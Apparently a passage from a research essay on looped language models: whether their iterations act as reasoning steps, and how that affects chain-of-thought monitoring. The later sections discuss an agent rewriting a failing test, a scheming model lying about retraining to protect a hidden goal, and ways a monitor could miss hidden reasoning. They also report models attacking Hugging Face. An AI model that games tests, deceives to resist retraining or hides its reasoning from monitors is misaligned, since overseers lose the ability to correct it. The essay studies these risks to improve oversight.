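The skip test reveals even less about Huginn and Ouro, because their blocks receive no iteration number. Skipping any one of eight iterations leaves the same block applied seven times to the same starting state. The test can therefore show whether the model needed all eight iterations, but not what any one of them did. If the state has nearly settled, so that each late iteration moves it by at most ε, skipping k of them changes the final state by at most kε.

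Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped models to check how much this matters, using two tasks, parity and adding one to a binary number. They varied input re-injection, how the model encodes token positions, the iteration schedule and the random seed. All 64 were perfect at the lengths they trained on, but accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Among models that differed only in seed, it could range from 10% to 95%.

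The tests could not rank these models by their accuracy on longer inputs. In the 50 models that solved enough inputs of length 24, skipping one iteration never changed a correct answer. Measures of similarity between iterations had rank correlations with accuracy on longer inputs of at most 0.32 in absolute value, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is good evidence that the tests miss important differences between models, but less direct evidence that they miss steps, since a model could work in steps and still fail on long inputs.

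The proposition applies to some text models more than others. Huginn's state settles, so the similarity of its later iterations isn't evidence about whether it took steps earlier. Ouro never quite reaches a fixed point, so differences between its iterations may still help show whether it takes steps.

### When each answer becomes final

Zhang and colleagues replace these tests with a measure of when the model finishes. For an input of length n, they read the model's answer at position i after every iteration and record the first iteration from which it no longer changes:

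τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that answer(i, t) = answer(i, T) for every t ≥ k

Here T is the last iteration. They use only inputs that the model solves, to separate how the model works from whether it can do the task. They then measure how τ at the slowest position grows with n. The table gives idealised values.

| Input length | Shortcut | Parallel: combines pairs, then pairs of pairs | Serial: one position per iteration |
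|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 64 | 2 | 6 | 64 |

A shortcut needs the same number of iterations at every length. A parallel method needs one more iteration each time the length doubles, so τ grows with the logarithm of n. A serial method needs twice as many iterations when the length doubles, even if it solves two or four positions per iteration.

Zhang and colleagues checked the measure by training a model on parity while revealing only one input per iteration, which forces the model to work serially. The measured τ grew by exactly one iteration per position.

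Related measures of early progress also predicted which models would handle longer inputs. In three groups of 16 models, Zhang and colleagues measured how fast the solved part of a training-length sequence grew, or how much of the sequence the model finished. The best of these measures had rank correlations of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.58 with accuracy on sequences two to four times as long. Similarity between successive hidden states had correlations of −0.02, −0.77 and 0.01. The −0.77 comes from the task that many runs failed to learn, where similarity helped separate failed runs from successful ones.

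A flat τ could come from a shortcut or from iterative refinement that always takes the same time. A growing τ doesn't prove that a model takes steps, since refinement may need longer on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues add that the readable answer may settle later than the computation behind it, so they draw conclusions about mechanism only where activation patching confirmed the moving frontier.

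### What would replace length in text

Olszowiec and colleagues measured something very close to τ in eight looped models by recording the iteration at which each answer token settled, but they had no equivalent of n. Prompt length can't substitute for n, because a 500-word story may lead to an obvious next word, while "(4+17)\*2+7 =" requires three operations.

The right replacement is the number of dependent steps the model must take before it produces a particular token. A researcher can set this number by asking questions that take two, three or four hops through the same facts, while keeping the length and wording of the prompt the same. This measure would work for questions built this way but not for ordinary text.

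To estimate growth, Zhang and colleagues need inputs of at least three lengths that the model solves, but text models often fail silent questions with more than one or two steps. Ouro also has only four iterations, so τ can take only four values, too few to distinguish logarithmic from linear growth. Reading the state after every layer would give 96 or 192 values. This would require trained probes or one of Wang and Reid's lenses for single iterations, because the logit lens is less accurate partway through an iteration. Zhang and colleagues leave Huginn and Ouro to future work, citing complications from tokenisation and answer format.

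### Two explanations for the result on Huginn

Sesodia and colleagues offer two reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little sign of steps in Huginn. The first is that Lu and colleagues trained no probes to read out the steps. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, probes found every hop of a four-hop path in most runs, while the logit lens rarely followed the path.

The output layer shows only what the model would write at that point. In the run where the lens worked best, it assigned at most 10% probability to nodes that the walk had already passed, although probes could still read them. The token position matters too. Shalev Merin cites work by Yu (2024) in which probes at the last token rarely detected intermediate steps in silent reasoning. Shalev Merin also mentions an unreviewed online test that found no intermediate values in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. That test resembles the Huginn study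 and may have the same weakness.

Training probes on Huginn would test this explanation directly. A negative result would not be conclusive, because one of Sesodia and colleagues' models answered correctly without any readable middle hops.

The second explanation is Huginn's training. Sesodia and colleagues' models each trained with a fixed number of iterations and could adapt their pace to it, but Huginn's number kept changing. Its weight updates were also computed from only the last eight iterations. Nearly all its forward passes in training had ten or more, so the first two iterations almost never contributed directly to an update, although they use the same weights as the rest. If Huginn took its reasoning steps early, training would have shaped them mostly as a side effect of updates computed from later iterations.

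If the problem is the readout, Huginn may have steps that nobody has found. If the problem is the training, Huginn may really lack regular steps, but a text model with a fixed budget could still have them. There is some evidence against the training explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' models kept a steady pace even when their schedule required different speeds at different lengths. A direct test would be to train two text models that differ only in whether the budget is fixed.

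### Finding steps that are not there

Probes can find information that lenses miss, but they need labels, and text rarely provides them for intermediate results. Text can provide labels for whether a final answer is correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports probes that predict correctness from the hidden states of Ouro and Huginn, but these predictions don't show how the model reached its answer.

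Even with labels, a researcher must choose how flexible the tool should be. This choice matters most in causal abstraction, a formal method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the hidden state into the algorithm's variables. They then swap one variable's value between two runs, as in activation patching, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

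*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that if the map between a network's hidden states and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. One assumption is that the hidden state preserves the whole input. An unrestricted map can use that information to produce whatever state leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map performs.

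Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. The model reads a sentence that introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. A flexible non-linear map matched the chosen algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every step, including before training. The fit of linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely. The non-linear map stopped matching well when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in fitting it, so testing on unseen names is a useful safeguard.

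A linear map would miss information that a model stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable non-linearly and using it in that form, but it cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, with clearly non-linear representations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger than this suggests.

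Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If the carry in 27 + 64 is replaced with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, a model that uses the carry should answer 81 instead of 91. Llama 3.1 8B adds such numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotating its hidden state produced no match for the carry. A slightly more flexible linear map, which also stretched and combined two dimensions, produced a match.

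The match was spurious. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and one that raises or lowers the answer by 10. The model still got 98.8% of sums right after the researchers removed both dimensions, compared with 99.1% before and 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions instead. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need these dimensions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

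### Tracing influence to an iteration

Data attribution asks which training examples shaped a model's behaviour, so it needs no labelled steps. A common estimate compares gradients, which give the direction in which an example would push the weights. If a training example and a test example push in the same direction, training on the first should reduce the loss on the second. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) split this estimate by iteration. A looped block's gradient on a test example is a sum of contributions, one per iteration:

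g(test) = φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(T)

The influence of a training example on iteration t is then the dot product of the example's gradient with φ(t), multiplied by the learning rate and summed over saved copies of the model. Summing these influences over all iterations gives the ordinary estimate.

On parity, influence rose and fell every four iterations for the input 0101…, so Kaissis and colleagues looked for a cycle in the hidden state and found four recurring states. A lookup table from these states to answers gave the correct result on all held-out alternating inputs. The running parity of 0101… is 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats, so the cycle fits a model that handles one digit per iteration.

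The method was much less informative for a chat model with 328 million parameters. On GSM8K, the last few iterations had nearly all the influence, and the final one usually had at least half, whether the model ran for 2 iterations or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its iterations.

Settling would produce the same pattern without a counter. φ(t) depends on how strongly a change after iteration t affects the final state. In a contraction with L = 0.5, that effect halves with every remaining iteration. If nothing else differed, the last iteration would account for about half of the total and the one before it for a quarter. Early steps that determined the answer could therefore have almost no measured influence.

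Step-resolved attribution is best used to suggest where to look. Kaissis and colleagues warn that the method doesn't show that removing a training example would change the model's behaviour, and that iteration numbers are hard to compare when the budget varies.

### A test for a text model

A better test would use plain language, have known intermediate results and measure the model before it settles. The design below borrows parts from several of the papers discussed here, but none of them applies it to a looped text model.

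**Task.** Each prompt names 16 people in two separate chains of eight. Fourteen shuffled sentences, such as "Bob passes the letter to Carol", describe all the transfers. The question names the first holder and asks who has the letter after one to six transfers. The model must reply with a name only. The number of transfers sets the length of the problem, while the prompt stays the same size. The chains don't close into a circle, so there is no shorter route backwards. The answer is never the last person in a chain.

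Each step's label is its intermediate result, the person holding the letter after that transfer. Every name should be a single token, and the names should change places from prompt to prompt.

A linear probe for each holder reads the state after every layer, at the answer position and at the names. Each holder is compared with the person at the same place in the other chain, because any name in the prompt may be readable. τ comes from the model's own answer at the same points.

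**Patch.** Suppose one prompt, the receiver, asks who is four transfers from Alice, and the answer is Emma. It also contains a second chain, Ravi, Sara, Tom, Uma, Victor. Another prompt, the donor, asks who is four transfers from Ravi. Its chain also reaches Tom after two transfers, but then continues to Wendy and Xavier. Once Tom can be read from the donor's state at the answer position, the researcher copies that state into the receiver's run. If the model continues from Tom using the receiver's sentences, it will answer Victor. If the copied state already held the donor's answer, it will answer Xavier. If the copy had no lasting effect, it will answer Emma. Tom's sentence should be in the same place in both prompts, in case the state identifies him by position.

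**Controls.** These should rule out the errors described above:

- Fit the same probes to shuffled labels and to a model with random weights.
- Test on names that did not appear in fitting the probes.
- Remove the directions that the probes use, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random ones.
- Copy a late donor state as well, which should produce Xavier. If it doesn't, the model is rebuilding its answer and a failed patch means little.

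| Pattern | Holders readable | Growth of τ with the number of transfers | Likely answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per iteration | One new holder at each iteration | One iteration per transfer | Victor |
| Constant number of steps (here two) | Every second holder at the ends of iterations, the others between layers | One iteration per two transfers | Victor |
| Steps in order, irregular pace | In order on each question, at varying iterations | Upwards, but unevenly | Victor, if the researcher times the copy separately for each question |
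| Refinement of the whole answer | The answer early, and earlier holders no clearer than the other chain | Little or none | Increasingly Xavier with later copies |
| No separable steps | None before the answer | No fixed prediction | No consistent answer until the copy is late |

τ is useful only if the model can solve questions with at least three different numbers of transfers. This may rule out current models, since Ouro-2.6B failed the longest questions until Wu and colleagues added a linear layer. Further fine-tuning could raise the success rate, but the result would reflect what the model learned from fine-tuning. If the holders appear in order but removing their directions does no more harm than removing random ones, the sequence is probably a by-product and shouldn't count as steps.

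## Which ways of monitoring a loop need it to work in steps?

The test with two chains of names suits a laboratory, where researchers choose the task and know every intermediate result. Companies that supervise AI agents on ordinary work don't know these results, and one way they monitor the agents is by reading the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading it for signs of intended misbehaviour is imperfect but promising. They warn that this kind of monitoring may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Researchers Concerned They’re Losing the Ability to Understand*, quotes their concern that future models may no longer "need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

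Written reasoning has already helped investigators. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

### Computation between written tokens

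Looped models worry people who monitor AI by reading its chain of thought, because looping allows more computation between one written token and the next. Effective depth is a good measure of this because it limits the length of an unwritten chain of reasoning. Attention can pass a result to a later token position, but normally only into a deeper layer, so the chain can have at most one step per layer of effective depth.

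By Wang and Reid's count, Huginn at 16 iterations has about as much room for hidden reasoning as the ordinary model Qwen3.6-27B (68 layers against 64), while Ouro-2.6B has three times as much (192). If each reasoning step took 16 layers, as a subtraction does in Llama 3 8B, Ouro could fit 12 steps before writing a token and the other two could fit four. These are upper limits, and a model may use far fewer steps. Huginn, for example, solved no more word problems without written working at 256 iterations, where its effective depth is 1,028 layers, than at 32.

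One way of saving memory could in principle remove the limit on unwritten chains of reasoning. A model stores what attention needs from earlier tokens, and Ouro normally keeps a separate copy for each iteration, so its first iteration reads only what the first iteration produced for earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can keep only the fourth iteration's copy while it writes its answer. This cut the memory for stored results to a quarter and barely changed accuracy on GSM8K (78.85%, against 78.92% with separate copies). The first iteration for a new token then reads the fourth iteration's results for earlier tokens, so an unwritten chain could continue from token to token. Ouro was not trained this way and has probably not learned to exploit it, but a model trained with the shortcut might.

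### Three ways to look for an unwritten decision

Suppose an AI agent has to make a failing software test pass and decides to change the test instead of fixing the program. If it doesn't write this down, someone with access to its hidden states could look for the decision in three ways. The findings in the table are illustrative.

| Way of monitoring | What it needs | Finding if iterations are steps | Finding if iterations only refine |
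|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument | Intermediate results in order | "The fix is long", then "the test can change", then "change the test" | "Change the test", with growing probability |
| Detecting a concept | A state that a known tool can read | The idea of changing the test, from the iteration that reaches it | The same idea in most iterations |
| Classifying the state | Labelled examples of similar behaviour | A score that may jump at one iteration | A score that changes little between iterations |

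Of these methods, only reading the argument needs the loop to work in steps. An irregular pace would make the argument harder to read, but reading it would still be useful because the order of the considerations would suggest which led to which. Developers could train a model to produce readable steps, as some researchers have, but its answer may not depend on them.

If iterations only refine the output, a monitor can read them as a series of drafts. Zhu and colleagues propose that Ouro produce draft tokens at an early iteration, which a safety check would examine before the user sees anything. The system would release only tokens that pass the check and that the last iteration accepts. This could stop harmful text early, but it wouldn't explain why the model was about to write it. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues surveyed, most answer tokens settled at the first iteration,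 so most drafts in those models would match the final output.

Checking early drafts could also raise false alarms. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's responses to a set of harmful requests became safer as it ran more iterations, even beyond the four used in training. A check on the first draft might therefore flag a response that the model would have refused to give after all its iterations.

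### Ouro's changing answers

Zhu and colleagues also claim that Ouro's latent reasoning agrees better with its final output than a written chain of thought does. They call a reasoning process faithful if it is procedurally correct and altering it would change the answer. Because they could not manipulate Ouro's latent reasoning, they instead checked whether the answer changed from one iteration to the next, which they call an "observational proxy".

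The data came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The model had to decide whether two short questions meant the same thing, which is often debatable. One pair labeled as equivalent asks how to prepare for the Union Public Service Commission and how to prepare for civil service.

Zhu and colleagues first tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. A linear probe on its output scores predicted its eventual answer with an area under the curve of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They take this to mean that the written reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

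Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict Ouro-1.4B's answers at the second, third and fourth iterations. Probes on states from the same iteration predicted its answer well, but probes on the state at the end of the previous iteration did not do so reliably. They also compared Ouro's answers to 1,000 pairs of questions across iterations. The second and third iterations agreed on 551 pairs, and the second and fourth on 361. From the fourth iteration on, successive answers were nearly always the same. They conclude that Ouro keeps updating its decision, as they would expect of a faithful process.

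The experiment shows that Ouro had not fixed its answers by the second iteration. But a model that made a new guess at each iteration and kept its fourth would pass the same test, because its earlier states would not predict its later answers, and its answers would differ between iterations until they settled. To meet their definition, the researchers would have to change an intermediate state and check that the answer changed in a way that the altered reasoning explains.

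The low agreement is a reason for doubt. With two possible answers, unrelated coin flips would agree on about 500 pairs in 1,000, so 361 is well below chance. A general drift towards one answer could produce this without the model re-evaluating any particular pair. If Ouro answered "yes" to 800 pairs at the second iteration and to 300 at the fourth, with no other connection between the two, they would agree on about 380 pairs (240 with "yes" and 140 with "no"). Counting the changes in each direction, and how many of them were corrections, would help to distinguish drift from reasoning.

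The comparison with Qwen has a problem too. If a probe can predict the final answer in advance, the written reasoning may have been a rationalisation, or the model may already have been able to answer and the reasoning confirmed it. Neither possibility implies that a model is more faithful if it changes its answer.

The result mostly counts against relying on drafts for monitoring. On these ambiguous questions, someone who used Ouro's second answer to predict its fourth would have been wrong 64% of the time. Yet Zhu and colleagues' screening proposal relies on early outputs being a reliable proxy for the final one. These findings can both be true if drafts predict routine words well and close decisions badly, but someone monitoring the model would most want to anticipate the close decisions.

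### Detecting a concept

A monitor that only checks whether a concept is present needs a tool that can read the state, such as the Jacobian lens. The concepts don't have to appear in any order, so the method works almost as well if the iterations are only refinements rather than steps. A concept such as changing the test might even stay readable for many iterations, which would give the monitor several chances to find it.

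Huginn's repeated weights make this easier. Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses to different iterations, and those that read the same distance ahead were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). One lens could therefore serve every iteration, but it works only within its range of about two iterations. Beyond that, it returns unspecific words regardless of what the state contains, which a monitor could mistake for the absence of a concept.

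Finding a concept in a model's hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a looped model on single facts and on questions that combine two of them. After the first iteration, the logit lens gave the correct middle entity a probability of almost 1, even on kinds of question held out of training. The model still combined facts imperfectly. Its answers improved when the researchers moved the hidden state at the position where the lens found the entity towards the entity's input embedding. Apparently the second iteration could not make good use of the entity in the form the first iteration produced.

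A monitor also has to distinguish ideas the model adopted from ideas it rejected. An agent that considered changing the test but decided against it could set off the same alarm as one that changed it. The difference is usually clear in written reasoning but may not be in a list of active concepts.

### Classifying states from examples

A classifier can work without steps or nameable concepts, because it learns whatever separates hidden states recorded while a model behaves badly from those recorded while it behaves well. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) trained linear probes on four versions of Ouro, using hidden states recorded 80% of the way through the layers for 8,000 safe and 8,000 unsafe answers to questions. They then tested the probes on 2,000 new answers. They repeated this with correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and ran Ouro for one to eight iterations.

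The probes' accuracy fell slowly with more iterations. This kind of monitor therefore doesn't need the later iterations, which may make it slightly less accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping partly degrades the information in the state. Some of the decline may come from running Ouro for up to eight iterations when it was trained with four.

If iterations only refine, checking all of them adds little because their results are not independent. Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar limit for next-token predictions, where a majority vote across iterations never helped any of their eight models.

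The classifier's main weakness is that it depends on its training examples. One trained on unsafe answers won't necessarily flag an agent that rewrites a software test. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes were much more accurate than monitors that read a model's output, but often lost this advantage when the new data differed even slightly from the training data. Neither looping nor step alignment would solve this problem, because the problem depends on which behaviour the developers thought to record.

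### Asking the model about its own state

Another approach is to ask the model. Chen and colleagues tested whether looping helps Ouro put into words what its hidden state contains. They asked Ouro to judge the same answers in text and compared its verdicts with the probes'. The gap in accuracy narrowed with more iterations, partly because Ouro's written verdicts generally improved and partly because the probes got worse.

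Ouro was also judging work by people and other models, such as maths solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. Its better verdicts show that it became better at assessing text, which is different from reporting on its own reasoning.

Their second experiment tested self-report more directly, using a method Lindsey developed for ordinary models. For each of 50 concepts, they computed a vector by taking the state for that concept and subtracting the average state for 100 others. They added this vector to Ouro's hidden state at one iteration, then asked Ouro whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran 64 trials per concept and subtracted the rate at which Ouro reported an injected thought when there was none.

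Ouro was more likely to detect concepts injected close to the last iteration, and it named them more accurately only when they were injected in the last iteration. Chen and colleagues conclude that its awareness of its own states is limited to the end of the computation. But Ouro tends to rebuild overwritten content at each iteration, so an early injection may have disappeared before Ouro could report it. Success at the last iteration is also ambiguous, because a vector added so late may simply push the output towards the concept's name. Chen and colleagues caution that they tested only one design, so the limits they found may not apply to looped models in general.

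Huginn did worse when Wang and Reid ran a similar test. It never named an injected concept in 97 attempts, although they could reroute the model's own computed content into words 98% of the time. They link the difference to training, since only Ouro learned to produce a readable prediction at every iteration. In either model, failure to name a concept would be poor evidence that the concept is absent.

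### What developers have said about looping

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the report as alarmist. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to give more detail on the architecture later. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

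In his most specific statement, Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. This ratio doesn't give the number of layers in Astra or how often it repeats them. On 9 September, Raschka's (2026) *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* still described claims about the architecture as rumours.

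Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the argument behind the ratio, which is that a looped model has only as much room for unwritten reasoning as an ordinary model of the same effective depth. On this view, people who accepted deeper ordinary models have no new reason to object to a modest loop. The argument holds unless later iterations pass stored results to the early iterations of the next token, as they do in Ouro's memory-saving scheme.

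It is less reassuring about future models, because a developer can add iterations without adding weights. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of iterations and end chain-of-thought monitoring altogether. The extra computation would discourage this somewhat, since Schwethelm and colleagues found that each extra iteration takes as much computation as the last but adds less. Astral Codex Ten adds that, with a fixed amount of computing power, every extra iteration leaves less for writing out reasoning.

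The evidence about other developers is third-hand. Mynet relays a TechCrunch article, which cites The Information's report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. This is not a statement by the companies or evidence that they use it.

OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor. Its system card, the safety report for the model, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and calls Astra "significantly more able" to control its chain of thought, as quoted by Understanding AI. Neither quoted passage mentions looping. Understanding AI says the decline seems to be partly a by-product of looping and may partly reflect smarter models writing less down, but it offers no experiment that separates the two.

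Its best evidence is an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the next best model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. This is a large difference, but the test doesn't show how much of it comes from looping, training or size.

Kahn reports that Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". RBC-Ukraine's *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, a news summary of Pachocki's longer essay on the problem, *An Alien Mind* (2026), lists three reasons: models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning, they interact more with other AI systems, and they are becoming more capable without written thoughts. Looping could contribute to the last, but the summary doesn't name it as a cause. OpenAI has an obvious interest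 in attributing the difficulty to something other than its design choices.

Models also differed in how well they controlled their written reasoning before the reports about Astra appeared. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 test in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, so a high score for one model is not a sign of looping. To measure the effect of looping, a developer could train two models on the same data with the same number of parameters, loop only one of them, and compare how much of their reasoning a monitor can follow.

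## Would scheming inside a loop show up as steps?

An AI system is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing aligned. This is more serious than changing a software test to make it pass, which an agent may do without hiding anything. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for systems that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. Such a system must understand the process that trains it, which he calls situational awareness. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% that standard training would produce a schemer, if it produces a goal-directed, situationally aware system somewhat more capable than people.

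One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope is that scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work back from its long-term goal to the value of behaving well, and it has to look out for chances to escape. Other systems don't need to do this, so schemers may perform somewhat worse. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or by making them reason in writing that people can read. Looping could reduce it again, because a looped model can do more reasoning before it writes a token.

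### What one deceptive answer requires

Suppose a developer asks an AI system whether it would object to retraining. The system wants to acquire computing power, which its developers would not allow, and it answers "No". To work this out when asked, it would need something like four inferences:

1. This question is a test, and the answer affects whether the developers retrain the system.
2. The developers would remove the system's goal if they knew about it.
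3. Hiding the goal protects it.
4. The answer should therefore be "No".

A model can recognise the test and the conflict of goals at the same time, because neither depends on the other. The decision to hide the goal depends on both, and the answer depends on the decision, so the reasoning is three steps deep. Nobody has measured how many layers each of these steps takes. If each took 16, as a subtraction does in Llama 3 8B, all three would take 48 layers. That is 12 iterations of Huginn but only one of Ouro-2.6B, so someone who read Ouro's state only at the end of each iteration would see the answer but not the steps before it.

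The answer doesn't reveal deception either, since an honest system with no such goal would also say "No". The system also might not make these inferences when asked. Training could have made the answer a habit, or the deception could consist of small biases spread over a long text.

| How the deception happens | What someone reading the iterations would find | Does step alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
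| Inferences made in order when the question arrives | "Test" and "retraining", then "hide", then "No", if the tools can read these concepts | Yes, it shows when each inference happens and where to intervene |
| A habit learned in training | "No" from the first iteration, with growing confidence | No, because there are no steps |
| A small bias at many tokens | Ordinary work on each token, tilted slightly | Hardly, because any steps would belong to the visible task |

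### Inferences made in order

A model that recognises a test has done nothing wrong, but a monitor would want to know whether its answer depends on that recognition. Knowing the order of the inferences would help. A researcher could replace the concept of a test with that of a casual conversation soon after it appears, let the remaining iterations run, and see whether the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". If iterations lined up with reasoning steps, the researcher would know when to make the replacement and which concepts should change afterwards.

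There is little reason to expect a looped model to scheme at a regular pace, with a fixed number of reasoning steps per iteration. Small models learned such a pace from many problems of the same kind with known chain lengths, and the loss on ordinary text seldom rewards it. Developers can train a model to produce readable steps in arithmetic, but they can't supply the correct steps for a motive they don't know about. A draft answer that changed from "Yes" to "No" between iterations wouldn't by itself show scheming, because Ouro also changed its answer about whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, where it had no reason to deceive.

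### A habit that needs no reasoning

A system might reason its way to the deceptive answer so often in training that the answer becomes automatic. Or it might give the same answer without ever having reasoned its way there, if training rewarded reassuring answers to questions that look like tests. The hidden states behind the answer could look the same in both cases, but Carlsmith's definition of scheming covers only a system whose good behaviour serves a plan to gain power. He also allows that a model's goals may be a tangle of heuristics and patterns of attention rather than a separate component.

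A learned response can have a simple mechanism. Olszowiec and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that one direction in the hidden state controls refusal of harmful requests in ordinary models. A deceptive response with a similarly simple mechanism could settle in the first iteration, as most answer tokens do in most of the looped models Olszowiec and colleagues surveyed. The model's iterations would then look the same as an honest model's, so the absence of steps would not be evidence of honesty.

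Developers would probably learn more by varying the question. If the system answers "No" to an evaluator but "Yes" when the prompt contains no sign of a test, it treats the two situations differently, whatever its iterations contain. Developers could also examine checkpoints from earlier in training, when the model may still have reasoned its way to the answer.

### A small bias at many tokens

If the developer instead asks the system for a long report on its own safety, the system could make each sentence slightly more reassuring without ever separately concluding that it should hide its goal. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless version of this in ordinary models that write out their reasoning.

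They measured how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without one fact about the patient. Call these rates p(with) and p(without). The fact must have contributed to at least this share of the right answers:

R = (p(with) − p(without)) / p(with)

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 10/50, so the fact influenced at least 20% of the right answers, though R doesn't show which ones. On one hard diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues counted only cases where the model was right less than 1% of the time when it didn't write out its reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers in these cases, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

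In a looped model, a bias like this would appear as a slight shift in the scores at many tokens. Even a complete record of the steps would describe the diagnosis but leave out the bias. A monitor would do better to combine a probe's readings across the text. If the bias shifts the reading by 0.2 standard deviations at each token, it can't be detected from any single token. If the errors are independent, averaging over 200 tokens makes the shift 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8 standard deviations of the average, which is easy to detect. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, so the real gain would be smaller.

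### What models can work out without writing

Redwood Research calls the ability to reason without writing a key risk factor for scheming. In another Redwood Research test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow links through several lookup tables and answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, it followed two and three links perfectly, and four links more than 75% of the time. An ordinary model can already complete a chain as long as the one behind the deceptive "No". But these links required only exact text matching. Recognising a test or a conflict of goals is vaguer and may be harder to chain.

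In more recent tests of GPT-6 Astra, Subramani found that the model does well on multi-hop questions, and Nanda showed that it can solve complex problems without a chain of thought (both cited in Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*).

Harder problems may still force a model to write out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how Emmons and colleagues (2025) showed that on sufficiently difficult tasks, models need the chain of thought to do the computation and so have to reveal their reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports part of this. On easy questions, probes could read a model's answer from its hidden state well before the answer was evident in the written reasoning. On hard questions, the accuracy of the probes and of a monitor reading the text rose together,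 so the model was probably still working out the answer as it wrote.

The diagnosis results show that this is not enough for monitoring. The models needed to write to solve the problem, but they didn't need to mention the influence a monitor would need to detect. Bürger and colleagues expect a model to reveal a consideration only if it needs many consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to that consideration. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested tasks of this kind, which would explain the better results.

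A single deceptive answer needs little reasoning, so a model would not have to write that reasoning out. A long plan to avoid detection over many actions might require written reasoning. Looping lets a plan be longer before the model has to write any of it down. Suppose a plan takes 40 inferences, each depending on the last and using 16 layers, for 640 layers in total. An ordinary 64-layer model would need at least ten forward passes, with written tokens carrying the results from one pass to the next. Ouro-2.6B, with an effective depth of 192, would need at least four. These are lower limits, since a token can carry only a small part of a hidden state.

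A model that has to write out its reasoning may still not write it plainly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Bürger and colleagues make an exception for models with such strong control over their chain of thought, which they don't expect to be readable just because it is long.

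### Evidence from looped models

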